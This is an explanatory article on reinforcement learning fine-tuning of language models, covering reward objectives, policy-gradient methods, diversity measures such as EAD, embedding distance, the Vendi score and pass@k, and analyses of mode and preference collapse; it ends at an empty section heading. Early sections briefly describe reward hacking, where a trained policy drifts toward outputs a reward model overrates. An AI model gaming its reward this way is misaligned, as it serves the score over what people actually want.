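# Reward optimisation and output diversity in the reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

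## How a language model is trained on rewards, and how diversity is measured

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, developers adjust a large language model so that its outputs earn a high score, called a reward. The reward can come from people's preferences, another model's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. Developers use the technique on chatbots, on models that work through mathematics and code, and on models that generate speech. It usually improves outputs by the standard the reward sets, but it often also makes them more alike, so twenty answers to the same question may amount to two or three different ones. Researchers call this mode collapse when many good kinds of answer, or modes, exist and the model keeps to a few of them.

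Similarity between outputs matters for some uses and not for others. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru needs only one answer. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) lists story generation, scientific research and red teaming (the search for prompts that make a model misbehave) as work that needs varied outputs. Variety also matters to anyone who samples many answers and keeps the best one, because extra copies of the same answer don't improve the choice.

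### From predicting text to imitating answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model gives every possible output a probability. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a policy and write π(y|x) for the probability of output y given prompt x.

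A setting called temperature, T, makes the token probabilities more or less even before a token is drawn. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three possible tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5; at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Temperature therefore changes diversity without any training, and diversity scores from two studies are hard to compare if the temperatures differ. For example, Kirk and colleagues sampled at 1 for their diversity tests, while Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled at 0.6.

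In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjust it to raise the average log-probability it assigns to each next token. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that this objective gives every token the same weight, whatever its quality. The resulting base model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the calendar of 2009.

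Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It has the same objective as pretraining, but the model now learns to predict good answers that people or stronger models have written in response to prompts. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from this point, called the reference model, to record where reward training started.

Lambert divides training after pretraining into three stages: SFT, which mostly teaches the model format and how to follow instructions; preference fine-tuning, which mostly shapes style; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves performance where a program can check the answer. Not every model goes through all three. The Olmo 3 family of open models, which Karouzos and colleagues studied, includes two lines that did and a third, RL-Zero, that was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Such families are useful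 because their developers release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's outputs. According to Wang and colleagues, labellers typically rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers break each ranking into pairs. They then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, to give the preferred output in each pair the higher number. Kirk and colleagues trained their reward model on about 64,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Once trained, a reward model can score millions of outputs without a person reading them.

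A language model can also do the comparing or grading, which is cheaper. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Either way, the reward is a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimised strongly for a high reward can drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

A verifiable reward replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or whether a piece of code passes its tests, and returns 1 or 0. This check is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it exists only for tasks with checkable answers. Like the other rewards, it usually scores each output on its own, so a repeated correct answer gets the same reward as a new kind of correct answer.

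### The objective and the basic update

Most reward training that uses a reference model aims at one objective, which Wang and colleagues put at the head of their survey:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and π_θ is the policy that those parameters produce. The prompt x comes from a set of training prompts, and the output y is a sample from the policy. E means the average over such prompts and samples, and r(x, y) is the reward. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref, and the number β sets the price of moving. For a single prompt the distance is

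KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs; the objective uses its average over prompts. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part.

For example, suppose that only two answers are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves the policy's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05, a value common in earlier work, which makes the penalty about 0.018. The change improves the training objective if it raises the average reward by more than that.

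The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking by keeping the policy close to a model whose outputs were already sensible. Some developers leave it out (β = 0), so a study of reinforcement learning does not necessarily involve a reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as recent examples of this omission.

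To raise J, one needs to know how it changes with θ. Leave the penalty aside for a moment. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum over outputs of π_θ(y|x) · r(x, y), and its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is the sum of r(x, y) · ∇π_θ(y|x). Nobody can add up all possible outputs. But ∇π equals π · ∇log π, by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over outputs that the policy itself produces:

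∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ]

An average can be estimated from samples, so the policy gradient method samples some outputs, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score.

In this raw form the method is noisy. If all rewards are positive, every sampled output gets a push upwards, the poor ones included, and only the difference in the size of the pushes carries any information. The standard repair is to subtract a baseline b(x), an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt. What remains is the advantage, A = r − b:

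∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ]

Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the baseline multiplies the sum of ∇π over all outputs, and that sum is zero since probabilities always add up to one. The subtraction does reduce the noise, and it makes outputs that did better than expected more likely and the rest less likely. Restoring the KL penalty only replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y) − β · log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

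Suppose a policy answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. With their mean, 0.25, as the baseline, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. Because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one, raising the probability of one output lowers the combined probability of the others, which include good outputs that were not sampled.

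Three methods built on these ideas account for most of the research. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates the baseline with an extra network, the value model, and reuses each batch of samples for several updates. Its clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set ratio. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the value model, and scores each output against the others in a group sampled for the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of output pairs, making the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. It needs no sampling during training and no separate reward model. GRPO and DPO are attractive largely because they use fewer computing resources. Wang and colleagues note that RLHF with PPO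 holds four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

### How speech becomes tokens

A next-token predictor needs discrete symbols, but recorded speech is a continuous wave, so it must first be converted into speech tokens, which are codes for short stretches of sound. *Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this. HuBERT, a network that has learned to represent speech from unlabelled recordings, turns the audio into 25 lists of numbers per second. A clustering algorithm defines 500 groups of such lists, and the program replaces each new list with the number of its nearest group. Where the same number occurs several times in a row, the program keeps one copy. Ten seconds of speech thus become at most 250 tokens from a vocabulary of 500, and a language model can learn to predict the next token as it would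 the next word. Another network, called a vocoder, turns the predicted tokens back into sound.

*Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025), a review of the field, divides speech tokens into acoustic and semantic ones. Acoustic tokens come from models that compress audio and must rebuild it accurately, so they preserve the signal's fine detail. This detail includes the speaker's identity and background noise, as *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) explains. Semantic tokens come from clustering, as in the HuBERT example, and mainly preserve linguistic content. Prosody (the pitch, rhythm, stress and pauses of speech) fits neither description well. It carries meaning, such as whether a sentence is a statement or a question, but semantic tokens can lose part of it. For example, merging repeated tokens removes information about how long each sound lasted.

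When speech is represented as a string of tokens, the output y is a sequence of speech tokens, π(y|x) is its probability, and the update is the same as above. Getting a reward takes more work. Lin and colleagues gave their model about three seconds of speech and sampled several continuations. They turned each one into audio with the vocoder, transcribed it with the speech recogniser Whisper, and had a text model, Mistral 7B, rate the transcript from 1 to 5. They paired high- and low-rated continuations for DPO, which they chose partly because running all these models during training would have taken too much computing. This kind of rating depends only on the transcript, so a flat reading and a lively one get the same score if they yield the same words.

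### Repetition, variety for one prompt, variety across prompts

People who call a model "repetitive" can mean different things. One is repetition in the strict sense, where words, phrases or sounds recur within a single output, as when a speech model gets stuck on a phrase. Measuring this takes only one output. For example, auto-BLEU, which Lin and colleagues used, gives the share of word pairs in a text that occur elsewhere in the same text. People may also mean that the model gives the same answer when asked the same question again, or that its answers to many different questions all sound alike, with the same opening compliment and the same closing offer of help.

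A model's output can be diverse in one of these senses and not at all in another. A model that returns the same good sonnet every time has no repetition within the poem, but no diversity across its responses to that prompt. A model can also give ten different dinner recipes when asked, but in the same format it uses for legal questions.

Kirk and colleagues wrote the distinction between prompts down as two formulas. Let D be any measure that takes a set of outputs and returns a diversity score. For each of N prompts, sample K outputs and call the set O_i. Then

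per-input diversity = (1/N) · Σ_i D(O_i)

cross-input diversity = D( one output from each O_i, pooled )

The measurements used 500 prompts, with 16 outputs for each. Per-input diversity is the spread among outputs for the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. Cross-input diversity is the spread among outputs that each answer a different prompt, so it partly reflects variety in the prompts themselves. Summaries of 500 different Reddit posts will differ in content even if the model writes them all in the same style.

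### Measures of diversity

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, before a whole output is sampled. For a set of probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p · log p. It is zero when one choice has all the probability and highest when every choice is equally likely. The three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90. Their entropy falls to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 1.04 at temperature 2, close to the maximum of log 3, about 1.10. Researchers often average entropy over all the token positions in a batch and track it through training. They call a fall towards zero entropy collapse.

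A model can have low token entropy and still produce varied outputs. For example, it might be certain at every position in a 200-token answer except one, where it chooses evenly between two continuations that lead to opposite conclusions. Its average token entropy is about 0.003, yet half its answers contradict the other half. Conversely, a model that picks freely among synonyms at every step has high entropy but may express the same idea in every answer. For this reason, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured the diversity of token predictions and generated outputs separately in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

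The remaining measures are computed from finished outputs. The oldest is n-gram diversity, the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. Long texts reuse common words, so this ratio favours short outputs. To correct for this, Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. both used expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary at the same length. The result is averaged over n from 1 to 5.

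Embedding distance is meant to measure how much outputs differ in meaning. A separate network turns each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs.

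Counting words and comparing meanings can give opposite verdicts. Suppose that two models each answer the prompt "How should I spend a free evening?" four times. The bookish model produces:

- Read a good novel.
- Curl up with some fiction.
- Enjoy an engrossing storybook.
- Open that paperback tonight.

The outgoing model produces:

- You could go swimming.
- You could go dancing.
- You could go stargazing.
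- You could go shopping.

All 17 words from the bookish model are different, so its single-word diversity is 17/17, or 1.00. The outgoing model uses 7 distinct words out of 16, which gives 0.44. By this count the bookish model is more than twice as diverse, although it made the same suggestion four times. Suppose an embedding network gives every pair of bookish answers a similarity of 0.9 and every pair of outgoing answers a similarity of 0.3. The embedding distances are then 0.10 and 0.70, so the outgoing model ranks as more diverse by this measure.

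The same reversal occurs in real models. On prompts for short stories, Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with the fully trained version that reasons before it answers. EAD was 0.23 for the base model and 0.80 for the trained one, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Whether training appears to have greatly increased or greatly reduced diversity therefore depends on whether vocabulary or meaning is measured. Two studies, by Karouzos and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, add a logical measure, which uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of outputs imply or contradict each other and counts contradictions as diversity. This measure can detect when two similar-sounding outputs make different claims.

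An embedding distance of 0.20 is hard to picture. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure with a plainer reading, the effective number of distinct items in a set. The idea comes from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population gives its effective number of species. To compute the score for n outputs, fill an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair, with ones on the diagonal. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ, which are never negative and sum to one, just as probabilities do. Then

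Vendi score = exp( −Σ_i λ_i · log λ_i )

The score is 1 when all the outputs are identical and n when n outputs are wholly dissimilar. With the similarities supposed above, the bookish model scores 1.4 out of 4 and the outgoing model 3.6. The score also depends on how evenly the outputs are spread. If ninety of a hundred outputs make one point and ten make an unrelated one, the score is about 1.4, whereas an even split would score 2. In a test on image captions, Friedman and Dieng found that five captions by different people scored 4.88 on average, while five produced by beam search, a method that looks for the most probable wording, scored about 3.

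The Vendi score also measures variety better than an average distance does when a set contains many kinds of item. If outputs fall evenly into two unrelated groups, the average dissimilarity over all pairs (counting each item with itself) is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 with four groups and 0.875 with eight, so each doubling of the number of groups raises it less. The Vendi score doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8. An average can also hide duplicates. Among models that generate molecules, one ranked near the top for average dissimilarity but last on the Vendi score, because its output contained clusters of near-identical molecules that were very different from everything else.

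Both measures are only as good as the similarity function they use. Friedman and Dieng warn that a function that is too sensitive makes every set look diverse, while one that is not sensitive enough makes every set look uniform. They also warn that random noise would score very well, so a diversity figure needs a quality figure beside it. When the Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the embedding distance, as in the Olmo 3 study, the two are expected to agree, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. With a similarity function that compares pitch and timing instead of words, the same formula could measure variety of delivery in speech.

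Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They separated diversity into variety (how many categories a collection contains), balance (how evenly items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are), and built sequences of collections in which only one of the three increased. A good measure should rank the collections in each sequence from least to most diverse. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three, and a measure called graph entropy did best overall. Disparity was the hardest to detect, and the measures did worse on real text than on simulated data.

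This is a problem for research on reward training, where mean pairwise distance is the usual semantic measure, but it is less clear how serious the problem is. Each test collection held 10,000 items, while a typical fine-tuning study compares 16 outputs for one prompt. A measure that orders large collections poorly may still detect a fall as steep as the one from 0.54 to 0.20, though small differences in embedding distance deserve more suspicion.

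### Pass@k: diversity that finds correct answers

For problems with checkable answers, a measure called pass@k needs no similarity function. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard, using it to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

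In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives the wrong answer on average. Take a model that is right half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75. Estimate p from two samples, and the estimate is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The formula turns these into 0, 0.75 and 1, whose average is only 0.625. Chen and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing n samples, of which c are correct, and computing the chance that a random choice of k from among them contains at least one correct answer:

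pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They drew 200 samples per problem.

The best sampling temperature depends on how many tries the model gets. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 gave the highest pass@100. A higher temperature makes the answers more diverse, which helps over a hundred tries because only one answer has to be correct. With a single try, the model does better by staying close to its most likely answer.

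Reward training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time, and two problems are enough to show how. Before training, suppose, a model solves the easier problem with probability 0.3 and the harder one with probability 0.05. Afterwards it solves the easier one with probability 0.9 and the harder one never. The averages over the two problems are:

| Samples (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
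|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

Training has more than doubled the success rate for a user who asks once, but roughly halved it for one who can draw 64 answers and check them. The curves cross between four and five samples. Beyond that point, more samples don't help the trained model, because it has already solved the easier problem and cannot solve the harder one.

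A drop in pass@64 does not prove that an answer has vanished from the model. If the harder problem kept a probability of 0.001 after training, average pass@64 would be 53%, which is hard to tell from 50% in a real experiment, but 5,000 samples would almost certainly include the answer. The measure also mixes accuracy with spread, since a model that is better at every problem scores higher at every k. A crossing like the one in the table suggests lost diversity.

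Pass@k has a limitation too, because it does not measure variety among correct answers. On the easier problem, both versions of the model reach practically 100% at k = 64, and they would do so whether the correct solutions used ten methods or one. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore also reports diff@k, the number of different answers, right or wrong, among the samples. Karouzos and colleagues compute the embedding distance once over all 16 outputs and once over the correct ones only. The comparison is useful because mistakes tend to be varied, so a model that stops making them becomes less diverse in a way few people would mind. The method requires a program that can identify correct outputs, so it cannot be used for a story, a piece of advice or a spoken reply.

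## Mathematical analysis: what the reward objective asks for

Diversity scores can show that a trained model's outputs have become more alike, but not why. One way to look for the cause is to work out which policy maximises the objective J. If that policy gives nearly all its probability to one kind of answer, then successful training produces mode collapse, and neither more data nor a better optimiser would prevent it.

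### The policy with the highest score

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. The objective is then

J = Σ_y π(y) · { r(y) − β · log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] }

The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), so it can go inside the logarithm:

J = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is almost a policy, except that its values do not sum to one over all outputs. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

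π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* gives

J = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so J is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Training with a KL penalty amounts to moving the policy towards π*, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. A perfectly trained model is therefore exactly as diverse as π*.

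Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible output. But Z cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

log[ π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ] = log[ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β

Under the optimal policy, the odds of one output against another equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the first output's reward minus the second's.

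Suppose that a prompt has two good answers. The reference model gives the common one a probability of 0.6 and the rarer one 0.3. The common answer has a reward of 1.0 and the rarer one 1.1, while everything else the model might write, with a combined probability of 0.1, scores zero. The optimum for several values of β is:

| Policy | Common answer | Rarer answer | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
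| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 62% | 34% | 4% |
| Optimum, β = 0.144 | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 42% | 58% | under 0.001% |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 0.009% | over 99.9% | practically 0% |

Near β = 0.144, the result is close to ideal because the bad answers are gone and both good ones remain. That value is 0.1 / ln 2, the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference odds, so it suits only this pair of answers. A training run normally applies one β to thousands of prompts.

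### Small gaps and exact ties

GX-Chen and colleagues draw two consequences from the ratio. One is that a modest difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, an output that scores 0.1 more than another with the same probability under the reference model becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a number with 44 digits. With the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, the factor would be only e², about 7. Values of β are hard to compare between studies, because only the quotient r/β matters and reward scales differ. But a learned reward model can easily misjudge an answer by 0.1, and at a low β the optimal policy would then almost always produce the overrated answer rather than an equally good alternative.

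The other consequence concerns ties, which are normal with verifiable rewards because every correct answer scores 1. When two rewards are equal, the last term of the ratio vanishes, so the ratio no longer depends on β. If the common and the rarer answer both scored 1.0, the optimum would keep them at two to one at any β. Lowering β removes wrong answers, but it doesn't make a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives more likely relative to other correct answers.

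Reference odds between individual texts can be extreme. If each token of one 200-token solution is 5% less probable than the corresponding token of another, the whole solution is about 28,000 times less probable. But the rule for ties also holds for groups of outputs, so a method of solution keeps the combined probability of all its wordings. A method with many wordings can therefore be common even though each wording is rare.

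GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of tied rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs ended with the model writing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. They present this as support for their analysis, but the collapse is greater than the formula predicts. At the optimum, the odds of 1 against 2 are the same as in the base model, so no run should have settled on 2, and a model that wrote a fair number of 2s at the start should have continued to. Part of the cause is probably how training moves the policy rather than where the optimum is.

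Reversing the KL penalty, so that it measures KL(π_ref ‖ π), helps less than its reputation suggests. Researchers often call the usual direction "mode seeking" and the reversed one "mass covering", and expect the latter to protect diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is gentler on reward gaps. At β = 0.01 the common answer in the table would keep about 6% instead of 0.009%. But outputs with equal rewards still get equal multipliers, so the reference model's imbalance stays. The paper also proposes a correction to the reward, called MARA, that raises the scores of good but unfamiliar outputs.

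### Preference collapse

When the reward comes from people's comparisons, the size of the gap depends on how many people agree. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ]

If 60% of people prefer A, the fitted gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the optimum at β = 1 gives A 60% of their combined probability, matching the labellers. At β = 0.1 the odds become 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, and A gets 98%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without a penalty, even a 51% majority gives A all the probability. They call it preference collapse when a model almost entirely disregards minority preferences.

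Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the reference model. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the reference odds by the preference odds, so if the reference model gives A only 10% and B 90%, A ends up with 14% even though most people prefer it. The optimum matches people's preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. To test how far real models are from this, the researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and computed how the model divided its probability within each pair. The shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, since each extra token lowers a text's probability. However, the test compares individual texts, and two texts that express the same opinion can differ just as much in probability, so it does not measure how much probability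 the model gives each opinion.

Dropping the reference model creates another problem, because most strings of tokens are nonsense and the reward model has not learned to score them. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, the objective's optimum matched the preferences exactly, but the small model OPT-1.3B stopped producing readable text. They had to bring the reference model back to discourage improbable strings.

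Whether a model should match the split is also debatable. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, a chatbot that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. One that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4, or 52%. When a model gives one answer to a user whose preference is unknown, the collapsed model therefore does better on average, although it fails the same 40% of users every time. Xiao and colleagues consider a different kind of use, such as a restaurant chain consulting a model about which dish to add to its menu. The chain needs to know whether customers divide 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and it can't learn this from a model that always names the favourite.

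### Training without a penalty

When developers set β to zero, the formula for π* no longer applies. Any policy that gives all its probability to the top-scoring outputs is then optimal, whether it always writes the same correct proof or spreads its probability over a hundred correct proofs. The policy that training reaches depends on the updates.

The simplest model of those updates gives each output i its own adjustable number z_i, called a logit, and computes probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k). The expected reward is J = Σ_k p_k · r_k. Raising z_i changes p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and every other p_k at the rate −p_k · p_i. Adding up the effects on J gives

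∂J/∂z_i = p_i · ( r_i − r̄ ) = p_i · a_i

where r̄ is the policy's average reward and a_i is the advantage of output i. Gradient ascent moves each logit at this rate. Since log(p_i/p_j) is just z_i − z_j,

d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

If two outputs have the same reward, they have the same advantage a, and the right-hand side is a · (p_i − p_j). While a is positive, the more likely output's lead grows, because an output that is sampled twice as often is reinforced twice as often, by the same amount each time.

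Suppose the common and the rarer answer again start at 60% and 30%, but now both earn a reward of 1, while a wrong answer at 10% earns 0. When gradient ascent has reduced the wrong answer to 1%, the common answer is at 79% and the rarer one at 20%. When the wrong answer is down to 0.1%, they are at 91% and 9%. Given unlimited time, the common answer's probability approaches 100%, but progress slows because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as wrong ones disappear. Each further tenfold cut in the wrong answer's probability takes roughly ten times as long as the one before.

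Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this equation and conclude that maximising expected reward itself causes collapse, even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise. They describe the divergence as exponential and say that it persists under KL regularisation. Both claims are too strong when rewards are tied. In the example above, the divergence slows down instead of accelerating, and a KL penalty adds a term that the equation lacks.

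Their remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. The pushes then no longer depend on how often an outcome turns up, and logit z_i moves at the rate r_i − p_i · Σ_k r_k. Movement stops when

p_i = r_i / Σ_k r_k

so equally good outcomes end up equally likely, wherever they started. To apply this in GRPO, Sinha and colleagues estimate each outcome's probability from the sampled group. If 12 of 16 samples reach one correct answer and 4 reach another, the rewards become 1/0.75, or 1.33, and 1/0.25, or 4.

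One test of the scaled reward used a grid where 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to another, with the same reward at both. Ordinary GRPO found both goals early in training but ended up going to the 35-path goal almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. If all paths had started out equally likely, preserving the initial odds would have sent 83% of attempts to that goal. GRPO with the scaled reward kept visiting both goals at similar rates. On HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid hypotheses, language models trained with ordinary GRPO recovered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid hypotheses in three domains, while those trained with the scaled reward recovered 44%, 90% and 61%.

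These are large gains, but the method needs a program that can recognise when two outputs reach the same outcome, which is easy for graphs or numbers but hard for essays. The method is also sensitive to its settings. At one setting, recovery in the causal puzzles was 44% with groups of 16 samples, 26% with 32 and 42% with 64. A policy proportional to reward can also work poorly when rewards are graded. If one excellent answer scores 1 and twenty weak ones score 0.1 each, the excellent answer gets only a third of the probability.

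### Noise that accumulates

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses an ideal update, which picks the next policy by maximising expected reward minus a penalty for distance from the current policy. This update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded outputs by the same factor, so their odds relative to one another never change. On this account, expected reward alone does not make the policy increasingly favour one equally rewarded output over another. Sinha and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they analyse plain gradient ascent on logits, which moves frequent outputs further.

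Real updates differ from the ideal because they use a limited number of samples. To isolate the effect of limited sampling, Huang and colleagues analyse a procedure in which a model repeatedly samples its own outputs and trains on them, with a reward of 1 for every output. This reward favours no output over another, so the average update is zero. Each update still moves the policy a little, depending on which outputs were sampled, and the next samples come from the altered policy.

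Random changes to a policy's probabilities lower its entropy on average, even when they favour no particular output. Suppose a policy chooses evenly between two outputs, so its entropy is 0.693 nats. If chance moves it to 60:40, with either output equally likely to gain, the average probability of each output is still 0.5, but the entropy falls to 0.673. Another step of the same size leads to 70:30 or back to 50:50. The step back raises entropy, but the step to 70:30 lowers it by more, so the average falls to 0.652.

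The theorem holds only where entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters, meaning that its graph curves downwards between any two points an update might connect. When one logit controls two outputs, entropy stops being concave once the likelier output's probability passes about 82%, so the theorem explains a decline in entropy better than it explains a complete collapse.

Huang and colleagues have some experimental support for the noise argument. They reversed the sign of the reward, so that every sampled output earned −1. If the only effect were that frequent outputs get pushed more often, this should have evened out the probabilities, because those outputs would now be punished more often. Under the noise argument, entropy should still fall on average, through rare but large drops, and they report seeing such drops. In ordinary reinforcement learning, methods that subtract a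 baseline preserved more entropy at a similar final reward. This also fits the noise argument, since a baseline reduces noise, although some of these methods change other things too.

The same paper separates harmless losses of entropy from harmful ones. For a reward of 0 or 1 and an accuracy of ρ, the entropy of the whole output is

H = h(ρ) + ρ · H_correct + (1 − ρ) · H_wrong

where h(ρ), the entropy of being right or wrong, is at most 0.69. In the authors' experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose the values are 60 and 20. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% then lowers total entropy from about 49 to 29, although the correct answers are as varied as before. Huang and colleagues therefore apply the KL penalty only to changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. In their training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics, this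 preserved about as much entropy among correct answers as an ordinary penalty did, and accuracy was higher.

### A guarantee that every output survives

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict all this. An appendix derives the formula for π* and observes that an exponential is never zero, so if the reference model gives every output some probability, π* does too.

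The proof is correct, but it uses a weaker notion of diversity. In the table above, the common answer at β = 0.01 still has a probability of 0.009%, which satisfies the theorem, but a user would need about 11,000 samples to expect to see it once. The appendix notes that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty weight approaches zero.

Unlike training without a penalty, training with one resists pushing an output's probability to zero, because the term −β · log(π/π_ref) grows without limit as the probability falls. When outputs have equal rewards, the penalty also pulls the policy back towards the reference odds. If β is small, however, this pull stays weak until the odds have moved far from the reference. In the example where gradient ascent has moved two equally good answers to 79% and 20%, with 1% still wrong, the pull from a penalty with β = 0.001 is only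 about a twenty-fifth as strong as the force driving them apart. A run that stops there is less diverse than the optimum of its own objective, which may help to explain the models that learned to write only 1 or only 2.

### From the equations to a training run

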